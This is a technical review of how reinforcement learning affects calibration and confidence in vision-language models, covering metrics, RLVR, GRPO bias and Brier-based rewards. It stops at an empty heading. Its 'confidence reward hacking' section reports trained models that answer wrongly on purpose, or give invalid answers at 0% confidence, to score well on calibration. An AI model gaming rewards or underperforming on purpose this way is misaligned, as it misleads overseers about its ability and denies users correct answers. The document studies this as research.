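# Calibration and confidence estimation in vision-language models after reinforcement learning

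## Confidence in vision-language models and how it is scored

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read charts, solve geometry problems from a diagram, operate software from screenshots and answer questions about medical scans. A VLM's confidence in an answer is an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. The VLM can write this estimate next to the answer as a number, such as "90%", or a researcher can compute it from the model's output probabilities or internal activity. A hospital could let software handle the high-confidence answers and send the rest to a radiologist, but only if the high-confidence answers are right more often than the others.

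A model's confidence can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers. For example, about 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence should be right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other, and it is easy to mistake a gain in one for a gain in both.

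Leading VLMs now go through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This raises accuracy on reasoning tasks, but its effect on confidence is less clear. Surveys find that released models are overconfident, and the rewards may be part of the cause. It is harder to determine whether a model's confidence after this training tracks its ability or is a by-product of the reward.

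### The parts of a VLM and the stages of its training

Qwen3-VL, a family of models with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, is a typical example. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), each model has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into feature vectors. A small network called the merger compresses each 2×2 block of features into one "visual token" the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the visual and text tokens together. It has no other access to the image, so its reasoning cannot use any detail that the encoder loses.

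Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns from large amounts of text and of images paired with text. The Qwen Team first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens, keeping the encoder and language model frozen. It then trained all the parts together on roughly two trillion more. The result is the pretrained checkpoint, a saved copy of the model before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

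The next stage, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), trains the model to reproduce example answers by maximum likelihood, raising the probability of each token in the example. Qwen3-VL's fine-tuning set held about 1.2 million samples, some with ordinary answers and others that also include a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer. The team then used distillation on text alone, training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one.

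*Preference optimisation* trains the model towards responses preferred by people or by a model standing in for them. In the classic order, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) comes next, using tasks whose answers a program can check. *InternVL3.5* (2025) describes a VLM trained in this order: pretraining, SFT, an offline preference stage that learns from a fixed stock of responses, and finally online reinforcement learning on responses that the current model generates. Qwen3-VL instead went through RLVR first, on mathematics, coding, logic, visual puzzles and locating objects in images, and then through a general stage in which judge models scored responses for helpfulness, factual accuracy and style.

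Papers often use the word "base" for a model that has already been post-trained. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, trained two medical VLMs with RLVR, one of them starting from Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct. Their tables label the starting checkpoint "Base", although, according to the pipeline above, it had already been through SFT, distillation and reinforcement learning. A before-and-after comparison from such a checkpoint measures the effect of further reinforcement learning on a narrow task, which may differ from the effect of reinforcement learning on a model that has had none.

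### What RLVR rewards

The objective is short. In the notation of *HopChain* (2026), training searches for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(I,q,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\; o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid I,q)}\,[R(o,a)],$$

where $I$ is an image, $q$ a question about it, $a$ the reference answer and $o$ the model's response. The reward $R$ is 1 if the response's final answer is equivalent to the reference, and 0 otherwise. Many set-ups add a small term for format. In *plain RLVR*, correctness and format are all that counts. Some researchers add a *confidence reward*, an extra term that depends on the confidence the model writes down.

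Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ responses, and GRPO scores each one against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G) + \epsilon}.$$

The number $A_i$ is the *advantage* of response $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, with a cap on how much one update can change them.

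Xie and colleagues used groups of eight responses. If format is ignored and six of the eight are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If two are right, each right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model, which is one reason to filter questions beforehand. The Qwen Team discarded image questions on which all 16 trial responses failed, and also dropped questions with a pass rate above 90%.

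Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of increasing advantages on questions where nearly all or nearly none of the responses are right, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. When seven of eight responses are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the medical experiments, the prompt asked for reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in one response. Plain RLVR does not reward the stated confidence separately, but training still raises or lowers the probability of its tokens along with those of the answer.

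### Five ways to get a confidence

"The model's confidence" can refer to at least five different measurements, and they need not agree.

*Answer probability* is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens and an input $x$,

$$P(y\mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x).$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.9. In multiple-choice tests, they can use only the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to sum to one.

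*Stated confidence* is a number or phrase the model writes to indicate how sure it is. Papers usually call it verbalized confidence. The model may write it with the answer or in reply to a follow-up question. Because it is generated as text, its value can depend on the wording of the prompt, and the model sometimes omits or garbles it. When that happens, Xie and colleagues record the confidence as 50%, as do Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, which compares answer probability and stated confidence across several VLMs.

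*P(True)* is a yes/no self-check. The researcher gives the model the image, the question and its own proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. The confidence is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two allowed replies:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

*Agreement confidence*, or self-consistency, measures how often a model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly on the same question. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) sampled ten answers per question and used the share that matched the majority answer. Xie and colleagues used the share that matched the one answer the model would give in use. Both measures are coarse, because with ten samples the share can only change in steps of 10 percentage points.

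A *hidden-state probe* is a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. One version in the medical experiments runs the finished response back through the frozen model, takes the last token's activation from a layer about five-eighths of the way up the network, and passes it to a small neural network. This small network must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so a successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it.

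| Signal | Access needed | Cost beyond producing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | Text output only | None if written with the answer, one more query if asked for afterwards |
| P(True) | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | One short query |
| Agreement confidence | Text output only | One full generation per sample |
| Hidden-state probe | Internal activations, plus marked answers to train on | One replay of the finished response |

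When a commercial model returns only text, the only available confidence measures are its stated confidence and the agreement among its sampled answers. Measuring agreement takes a lot of compute because the model must generate a full reasoning trace for each sample.

The choice of confidence signal can reverse a conclusion. Dang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ConBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. The model's answer probabilities separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.86 (defined below; 0.5 is chance). Its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.36, meaning that it tended to state higher confidence on the answers it got wrong.

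### Three scores

Write $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, between 0 and 1, and $z_i$ for its correctness, 1 or 0.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar z_b - \bar c_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$, with accuracy $\bar z_b$ and mean confidence $\bar c_b$. Fifteen equal bins are a common choice. Lower is better.

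The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, and again lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2.$$

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac12\,P(c^{+} = c^{-}).$$

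Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence of a randomly chosen correct answer and $c^{-}$ is that of a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. ECE measures calibration, AUROC measures discrimination, and the Brier score reflects both.

A model's calibration can differ widely from its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives 60% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 95% for its six right answers and 85% for its four wrong ones.

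| | On the 6 right | On the 4 wrong | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Model B, rescaled | 95% | 5% | 0.05 | under 0.01 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Model B is badly overconfident, yet a user who knew to check every answer below 90% confidence would catch all four errors. ECE and the Brier score both rank A ahead of B. A's Brier score of 0.24 comes entirely from its failure to separate right answers from wrong ones (0.6 × 0.4), while B's 0.29 comes entirely from miscalibration. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With five wide bins instead of fifteen, B's two confidence values would share a bin, and its ECE would drop to 0.31 without any change in the model.

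B's problem has a cheap fix. *Temperature scaling* converts each confidence to log-odds, divides by a constant $T$, and converts back:

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

$T$ is fitted once, on questions with known answers. Scaling by $T$ keeps the confidences in the same order, so AUROC stays at 1. However, it cannot move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other, so it only partly corrects Model B. The best $T$ for Model B by log-loss is about 2.8, which turns 95% and 85% into 74% and 65%. The Brier score improves to 0.21, but ECE gets slightly worse, at 0.41, because confidence also falls on the right answers, where it should be high. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the log-odds, corrects the remaining miscalibration. A slope of 5 and an offset of −11.7 produce the last row of the table.

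No such method helps Model A, because it gives every answer 60% confidence and any function would map them all to the same new value. Rescaling can correct how large confidences are, but it cannot create a difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Welch and colleagues note, in choosing their metrics, that good calibration does not guarantee a reliable ranking. In judging how reinforcement learning affects a model's self-knowledge, a loss of discrimination is therefore more serious than a loss of calibration, which an engineer with a few hundred marked answers can often undo, at least on questions like the ones in that set.

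### Two traps in before-and-after comparisons

Reinforcement learning changes accuracy, which affects ECE even when the model's confidence stays the same. For example, a model that gives 95% confidence to every answer and gets 44% right has an ECE of 0.95 − 0.44 = 0.51. If training raises its accuracy to 64% and its confidence stays at 95%, ECE falls to 0.31 and the Brier score falls from 0.51 to 0.33. Both scores improve only because accuracy rose. The model's confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so AUROC is 0.5 before and after training.

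Much the same happened in the medical experiments. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy from 44.3% to 63.9% and lowered its ECE from 0.539 to 0.359. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.579 to 0.535, a drop smaller than the variation between training runs. The comparison is also imperfect because Xie and colleagues derived the starting checkpoint's confidence from the probabilities of the confidence tokens, but took the trained model's from the number it wrote. Still, the ECE gain fairly clearly came from the higher accuracy, since ECE after training nearly equaled the 36.1% error rate, as expected from a model that always writes 100%.

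In the audited run, the trained model gave 100% confidence on 1,060 of 1,061 test questions, and a second model, MedGemma 1.5, did so on all 1,061. When a model gives every answer the same confidence, every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 0.5. A model that spreads its confidence widely but at random also scores about 0.5. The score therefore doesn't distinguish random confidence from constant confidence, although a model with constant confidence might have plenty of information about its errors that it fails to express.

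AUROC alone does not distinguish between these. Counting the distinct confidence values helps, as does testing another signal on the same answers. For the trained Qwen model, agreement across eight samples reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the same test, so its behaviour contained information about which answers were wrong that was missing from the confidence number it wrote.

A milder version of the problem remains even without a collapse, because training changes which questions a model gets wrong. If training removes the mistakes that were easy to spot, AUROC can fall even though the model's confidence estimate for any given answer is no worse. Comparing the two checkpoints on questions where correctness did not change would help to separate these effects.

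### What the image adds

In a text-only model, a wrong answer usually comes from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. A VLM can also misperceive the image. It may misread a bar on a chart and then reason correctly from the wrong value, or read the bar correctly and make an arithmetic error. Plain RLVR does not distinguish between these errors because it gives a single reward at the end of the response and assigns every step equal credit or blame, regardless of its contribution. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of RLVR.

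A single confidence number has to cover uncertainty about both the image and the reasoning. Welch and colleagues point out that the visual evidence may stay ambiguous while the written reasoning converges on a conclusion. A confidence score that mostly reflects how well the answer follows from the reasoning will then be high despite the uncertainty about the image.

The opposite problem occurs when a model answers without relying on the picture. Because bananas are usually yellow, a model that answers "yellow" from language habits will often be right about a banana it has not processed. Plain RLVR gives that correct answer the full reward. To filter out such cases, the Qwen Team removed every visual mathematics problem that one of its models could solve without the image when it assembled reasoning examples for fine-tuning.

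A vision-language model can base its confidence, as well as its answer, on language habits instead of the image. Ordinary metrics would not detect this, since a guess from habit may come with well-calibrated confidence. Xie and colleagues test for it by keeping the question and swapping the image for another real one that changes the correct answer. They then check whether confidence drops, looking only at cases where the model was right on the first image and wrong on the second. The second image needs to be real because a blank one might lower confidence simply by looking unlike anything in training.

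### Three readings of the same number

Suppose that, after reinforcement learning, a VLM is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. There are still three competing explanations for how it produces that confidence figure.

On the most generous account, a model's confidence reflects how well the image and the reasoning support the particular answer it gave. If so, right answers should get higher confidence than wrong ones, even among questions of the same type and difficulty, and even when the model answers the same question differently on different attempts. Confidence should also fall when the image is swapped for one that makes the answer wrong.

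Alternatively, confidence may *repeat a learned success rate* for questions of this kind. Suppose a model gets 90% of colour questions and 40% of counting questions right, and always states those percentages as its confidence. On a test with ten questions of each type, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.77, although it has assessed no individual answer. If this account is right, AUROC will drop to 0.5 within each type, and swapping the image will not change the stated confidence as long as the question still looks like the same type. Calibration will also worsen on new data where the success rates differ.

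The boundary between these two accounts is less sharp than it looks. If kinds of question are defined finely enough, confidence based on the kind of question becomes an estimate of how hard this exact image and question are, made before any answer exists. Such an estimate would pass the test within types and might well change if the image were swapped. Repeated attempts are the cleaner test because the estimate would fail it, since it has to give the same confidence to right and wrong answers to one question.

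The remaining possibility is that confidence is a *reward artefact*, meaning that it reflects what training rewarded and not the model's assessment of this answer. If so, changing the reward should change confidence even if accuracy stays the same. Confidence may also cluster at a few values, as it did at 100% in the medical models, and differ little between right and wrong answers, across question types or across images.

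Showing that a reward shaped the confidence does not establish this last account. Rewarding accurate confidence could produce a real assessment of each answer, a table of success rates, or some mixture, and the reward would have shaped the confidence in every case. Experiments need to vary the reward and the answer separately to tell which one the confidence follows. The result may also differ between signals in one model. In the trained Qwen model, a stated confidence stuck at 100% fits the artefact account well, but the agreement between the model's samples clearly carries information that the account does not explain.

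## What each training objective rewards

Training moves a model towards the probabilities that would score best on its objective, even if it never reaches them. Those probabilities are calibrated under maximum likelihood, the objective of pretraining and SFT, but often aren't under a right-or-wrong reward. Most of the theory comes from work on text-only models, but it also applies to VLMs, because an image only adds to the input that the model's probabilities depend on.

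### Maximum likelihood

Suppose a VLM has to read many photographs of a dial whose needle is too thin for its vision encoder to register. The language model cannot tell the photographs apart. Answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. If the model puts probability $q$ on A, its average log-likelihood is

$$0.6\log q + 0.4\log(1-q).$$

The expected log score is highest at $q = 0.6$, the true probability of A, where it is −0.67. A model that puts 0.92 on A scores −1.06 on average, and one that puts 0.99 on A scores −1.85, because its score is so low whenever B is right. A scoring rule is *proper* if no reported probability scores better on average than the true one. The log score and the Brier score are both proper.

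Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, state the same point for whole distributions:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log \pi(y\mid x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi) + \text{const}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they match. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore gives each answer the probability it has in the data.

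Real models minimise the loss only roughly, and only over the functions their architecture can represent. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can be close to calibrated without reaching the lowest possible loss. It is close to calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of its finished predictions, such as lowering every 70% to 60%, would reduce its loss by much.

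This guarantee applies to loss on the whole population of questions, but a training set is a finite sample. If the dial photographs differ in an incidental detail such as the wallpaper, a large model can memorise which wallpaper goes with which answer. It then minimises its training loss by putting 100% on every recorded answer, and it will be overconfident on new photographs. Repeated passes over a small fine-tuning set make this more likely.

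A model can be calibrated about its next token without being calibrated about the answer it gives, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) groups sampled responses by meaning and takes the share of the largest group as the confidence, which is a form of agreement confidence. The paper's explanation is that pretraining might calibrate this share because a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss. A model that gives 70% of its samples to one answer but is right only 60% of the time could do so by making every phrasing of that answer less likely, provided it can predict, before writing its first word, how often it will end up at that answer.

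A model can plausibly predict its answer before writing it when the answer is a short fact, but not when it requires a long calculation, because the model has to do the calculation to find the result. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that pretrained models would be well calibrated when answering in a word or a sentence, but that good calibration would not be guaranteed after chain-of-thought reasoning or instruction tuning. Their tests on models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters matched these predictions. They prove the link between calibration and the absence of easy reductions in training loss, but they assume that pretraining finds those reductions.

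A further problem with SFT on reasoning traces is that the model learns to put nearly all its probability on whatever the trace concluded, because the final answer in the examples almost always repeats that conclusion. This probability accurately estimates how often answers match their traces, but it has little to do with how often the traces are right. Maximum likelihood doesn't calibrate stated confidence either, because the loss doesn't include the model's own success rate. If the examples contain "90% sure", the model learns how often that phrase occurs in such contexts.

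### A right-or-wrong reward

Plain RLVR replaces the logarithm with a reward of 1 or 0. On the dial questions, a model that answers A with probability $q$ earns on average

$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q.$$

This is a straight line, so its maximum is at the end rather than at 0.6. The best policy therefore answers A with 100% probability, but it is right 60% of the time.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use this linearity to argue that overconfidence is built into RLVR. Their claim that any optimum puts all its probability on one correct response is too strong, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, as their appendix shows. Full confidence in the right answer is also perfectly calibrated on a question the model can solve. Calibration suffers on questions the model cannot resolve, like the dials, and on new questions that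 resemble solved ones but have different answers.

Some set-ups add a penalty of weight $\beta$ on the KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the starting checkpoint. The optimum is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is the expected reward of answer $y$. Take a calibrated reference that puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, with $\beta = 0.1$. The odds on A go from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1} \approx 11.1$, which is a probability of about 0.92. Sampled accuracy rises from 52% to 58%, because the model now gives the likelier answer more often. It has learned nothing new about any dial.

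A penalty of weight 1 would hold the probability to about 0.65, but Ma and colleagues set the weight to zero, and *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes dropping the penalty as common practice. GRPO also weakens any penalty that remains, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group. For 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division makes the reward at least twice as large relative to the penalty.

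Sharpening of this kind does not necessarily destroy discrimination. Suppose the likelier answer to another set of look-alike questions is right 80% of the time. With the same penalty and a calibrated reference, training raises that answer's probability to 0.9994. This probability and the earlier one are both far too high, but they are still in the right order. Temperature scaling with $T$ of about 5.5 would bring them back to roughly 79% and 61%. The order is lost only when probabilities get so close to 1 that they are effectively tied, which eventually happens in training without a penalty.

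When the model reasons before answering, the sharpening happens mostly in the reasoning trace. The trace usually determines the answer before the model reaches its answer token, which then copies the conclusion. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from their starting models to see whether some traces led to well-calibrated answer tokens. They found none, so reinforcement learning could not have favoured such traces even if it had rewarded them.

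### Stated confidence under plain RLVR

The right-or-wrong reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence. It is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whether the stated confidence is 10% or 100%.

GRPO applies the response's advantage to the confidence tokens. But if the confidence comes after the answer, these updates cancel on average, because every number the model might write after a given trace and answer has the same expected advantage. Training can still change the confidence indirectly, because updates to the reasoning and answer tokens change weights that also produce the confidence. The numbers can also drift at random because the number of samples is finite, and a format reward can favour numbers that parse. If the model writes its confidence before the answer, the number can influence the answer, so the updates no longer cancel.

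So the medical VLMs' constant stated confidence of 100% had no effect on their reward. Any change in stated confidence under plain RLVR is a side effect, and its direction cannot be predicted from the objective.

### Adding a Brier term

The obvious remedy is to pay for honest confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the correctness reward. With a general weight $w$ on the penalty, the reward is

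$$R = z - w\,(c-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - w\left[\,p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\,\right].$$

Its derivative with respect to $c$ is $2w(p-c)$, so the best confidence is $c = p$ for any positive weight. Substituting this gives the value of an honest answer:

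$$V(p) = p - w\,p(1-p).$$

| Chance of being right | No Brier term | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

At $w = 1$ the expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model earns most by giving its best answer and reporting its confidence honestly. At $w = 2$, an honest attempt with a 40% chance of success earns −0.08 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

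Even at $w = 1$, the incentive to improve is uneven. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 under plain RLVR, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. The model therefore has relatively little to gain from getting slightly better at very hard questions.

The Brier term also rewards confidence that only repeats a learned success rate. For the earlier model that gets 90% of colour questions and 40% of counting questions right, always stating 65% gives an average Brier penalty of 0.23. Stating the success rate for each question type lowers the penalty to 0.165, and stating 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one would lower it to zero. Assessing each answer correctly brings the highest reward, but the success rates may be much easier to learn.

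### Confidence reward hacking

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *confidence reward hacking* for answering wrongly on purpose so that low confidence is accurate. A model can always do this by writing gibberish.

Damani and colleagues derived a condition that rules it out when the bonus for a correct answer is a constant $\lambda$. If $S(c,z)$ is the penalty for confidence $c$ and outcome $z$, a better chance of success never lowers the expected reward as long as

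$$S(c,1) - S(c,0) \le \lambda \quad\text{for every } c.$$

A right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one stated with the same confidence $c$, so the bonus for correctness must be at least as large as any extra penalty on the right answer. For the weighted Brier penalty, this extra penalty is $w(1-2c)$, which is largest at $c = 0$, so a bonus of 1 is enough exactly when $w \le 1$. For the log score, it is $w\log\frac{1-c}{c}$, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

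Tan and colleagues extend this to any pair of smooth functions $f(c)$, the reward for a right answer, and $g(c)$, the reward for a wrong one. Their conditions are

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(0^+) \ge g(0^+).$$

The equation makes honest confidence optimal. The sign condition means that higher confidence increases the reward for right answers and decreases it for wrong ones, and the last inequality removes the incentive to answer incorrectly. Plain RLVR, with $f = 1$ and $g = 0$, passes only in a weak sense, because its reward doesn't depend on confidence and honesty is therefore just one of infinitely many optima.

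Models sometimes find the exploit. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model, on a version of the HotpotQA question-answering dataset with some of the source passages removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier, $w = 1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier, $w = 2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

At $w = 2$, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as expected if the model gives up on questions where its chance of success is below 50%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level. On another mathematics set, it barely reduced accuracy, even on hard problems with a success rate of about 32%. The incentive alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome, and Tan and colleagues leave open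 what else does. I suspect the model also has to find the exploit by chance during sampling, but nobody has tested that.

The log score shows the same pattern. Damani and colleagues had a model guess the next draw from a five-way lottery and let it give a deliberately invalid answer instead. Under the log reward, the model chose the invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. The same reward did not cause this collapse on ordinary HotpotQA questions.

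Rewards that satisfy the conditions can still differ in which errors they penalize more. One reward in Tan and colleagues' study gives $f(c) = c$ for a right answer and $g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. When the true chance of being right is 60%, stating 80% instead of 60% lowers the expected reward by 0.077, and stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. Under the Brier penalty, both lower it by 0.04. This asymmetry matters because training never reaches the optimum exactly, and the trained models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less.

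### The claimed conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma and colleagues claim that improving accuracy and improving calibration require opposing changes to an overconfident model. If so, the two goals would conflict even in a well-designed reward that combines them.

Their theorem concerns many sampled responses to one question. Let $t$ be the share that are right, $R$ the correctness of a response, $\phi$ its confidence and $\bar c$ the average confidence. The theorem assumes that the model is overconfident ($\bar c > t$) and that right responses tend to have higher confidence ($\operatorname{Cov}(R,\phi) > 0$). The calibration loss is $\ell(\bar c, t)$. The proof compares the direction that raises accuracy with the direction that lowers this loss, using an inner product that is negative when the two oppose each other, and arrives at

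$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar c}\,\operatorname{Cov}(R,\phi) < 0.$$

The intuition is that lowering average confidence means producing fewer of the high-confidence responses, which are also the ones more likely to be right.

However, the proof treats the target $t$ as fixed, although $t$ is the model's own accuracy and changes with every update. The step relies on an "Assumption 3" that the theorem doesn't list. With squared error as the loss and the missing term restored, the inner product becomes

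$$2(\bar c - t)\,\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(R) - \operatorname{Cov}(R,\phi)\bigr].$$

Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, the covariance cannot exceed the variance, and the inner product with the real target is strictly positive for an overconfident model with some right and some wrong responses. If we treat the ten answers from the earlier Model B (95% confidence on six right, 85% on four wrong) as responses to one question, the inner product is −0.015 with a frozen target and +0.134 with the real one. Producing more right responses raises accuracy much faster than average confidence, so the gap between them narrows.

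The theorem could still describe a training set-up that freezes the target while letting the calibration loss act on the reasoning tokens, but it doesn't establish a conflict between the two goals themselves. For the Brier penalty on single responses, any conflict arises instead on hard questions where the model accurately reports low confidence, because a wrong answer then receives a smaller penalty than a right one. The correctness bonus outweighs this difference when $w \le 1$.

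The experiments are also inconclusive about whether the gradients conflict. Damani and colleagues saw both parts of their reward rise together during training, but Ma and colleagues measured lower accuracy with the same kind of reward on competition mathematics. The weak incentive at low $p$ might explain that loss even if the gradients don't conflict.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, applies the correctness reward to the reasoning tokens and a separate reward to the confidence tokens, so the confidence reward cannot directly encourage wrong answers. But the confidence reward uses absolute error, which, as Tan and colleagues note, is not a proper scoring rule. Its target is halfway between the group's accuracy and the correctness of the individual response. If 60% of the group's responses are right, the target is 80% for right responses and 30% for wrong ones, and a model that cannot distinguish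 them maximizes its expected reward by stating 80% confidence.

### How GRPO can spoil a proper reward

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that the training algorithm can cause overconfidence even when the reward is proper. Their models predict the probability of a yes-or-no event, and the reward is the log-likelihood of what happened. All the predictions in a group face the same outcome.

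GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which differs between outcomes. Suppose the event happens 70% of the time and the model's predictions cluster around 70%. When the event fails to happen, the log scores spread out more than when it happens, so GRPO divides them by a larger number. That shrinks the penalty for having been too confident. If the predictions cluster tightly around $m$ and the true probability is $p$, the formula for the biased advantage implies that the most favoured prediction has odds of

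$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

When the model predicts the correct 70%, the favoured prediction is 84%. Once the model moves to 84%, the favoured prediction becomes 93%, then 97%, and so on towards 100%. The same approximation gives the same result for the Brier score.

In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO had an ECE of 0.239, which fell to 0.002 when the division by the group's standard deviation was removed. When Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-perturbation experiments, removing the division lowered ECE from 0.292 to 0.036, with nearly equal accuracy. PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning algorithms that do not divide by the group's standard deviation, were also well calibrated.

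The set-up differs slightly when a VLM states confidence in its own answers, because a group usually contains both right and wrong answers. The two set-ups are the same when every response gives the same answer, as with the unreadable dials. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both removed the division, so overconfidence in a study that keeps it may come from the algorithm as well as the reward. In plain RLVR, the linear reward sharpens answer probabilities even without this bias.

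### Predictions that experiments can check

- SFT on short answers should bring answer probabilities closer to the true success rates even where accuracy barely changes. The benefit should shrink with repeated passes over a small dataset, and answer tokens that follow a reasoning trace should stay close to 100%.
- Plain RLVR should raise answer probability and agreement by more than it raises accuracy. AUROC should suffer less than calibration, and temperature scaling should repair much of the damage. If AUROC drops sharply on questions whose correctness did not change, before the probabilities have saturated, sharpening alone cannot be the cause.
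- Stated confidence has no predicted direction under plain RLVR. If it rises in model after model, the explanation has to come from somewhere other than the reward, such as habits from earlier training.
- A Brier term with $w \le 1$ should calibrate stated confidence at little cost in accuracy. With a larger weight, any losses should fall mainly on questions where the chance of success is below $1 - 1/w$.
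- Repeated attempts at one question should show whether a confidence reward taught the model its success rates or a real assessment of each answer. With a real assessment, discrimination should survive a change of dataset better than calibration does.

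## Surveys of confidence in released models

Most published measurements of VLM confidence come from surveys, in which researchers ask finished models from several companies the same questions and compare the results. These surveys show how overconfident released models are and which remedies work. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, data and architecture.

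### Models that reason with images

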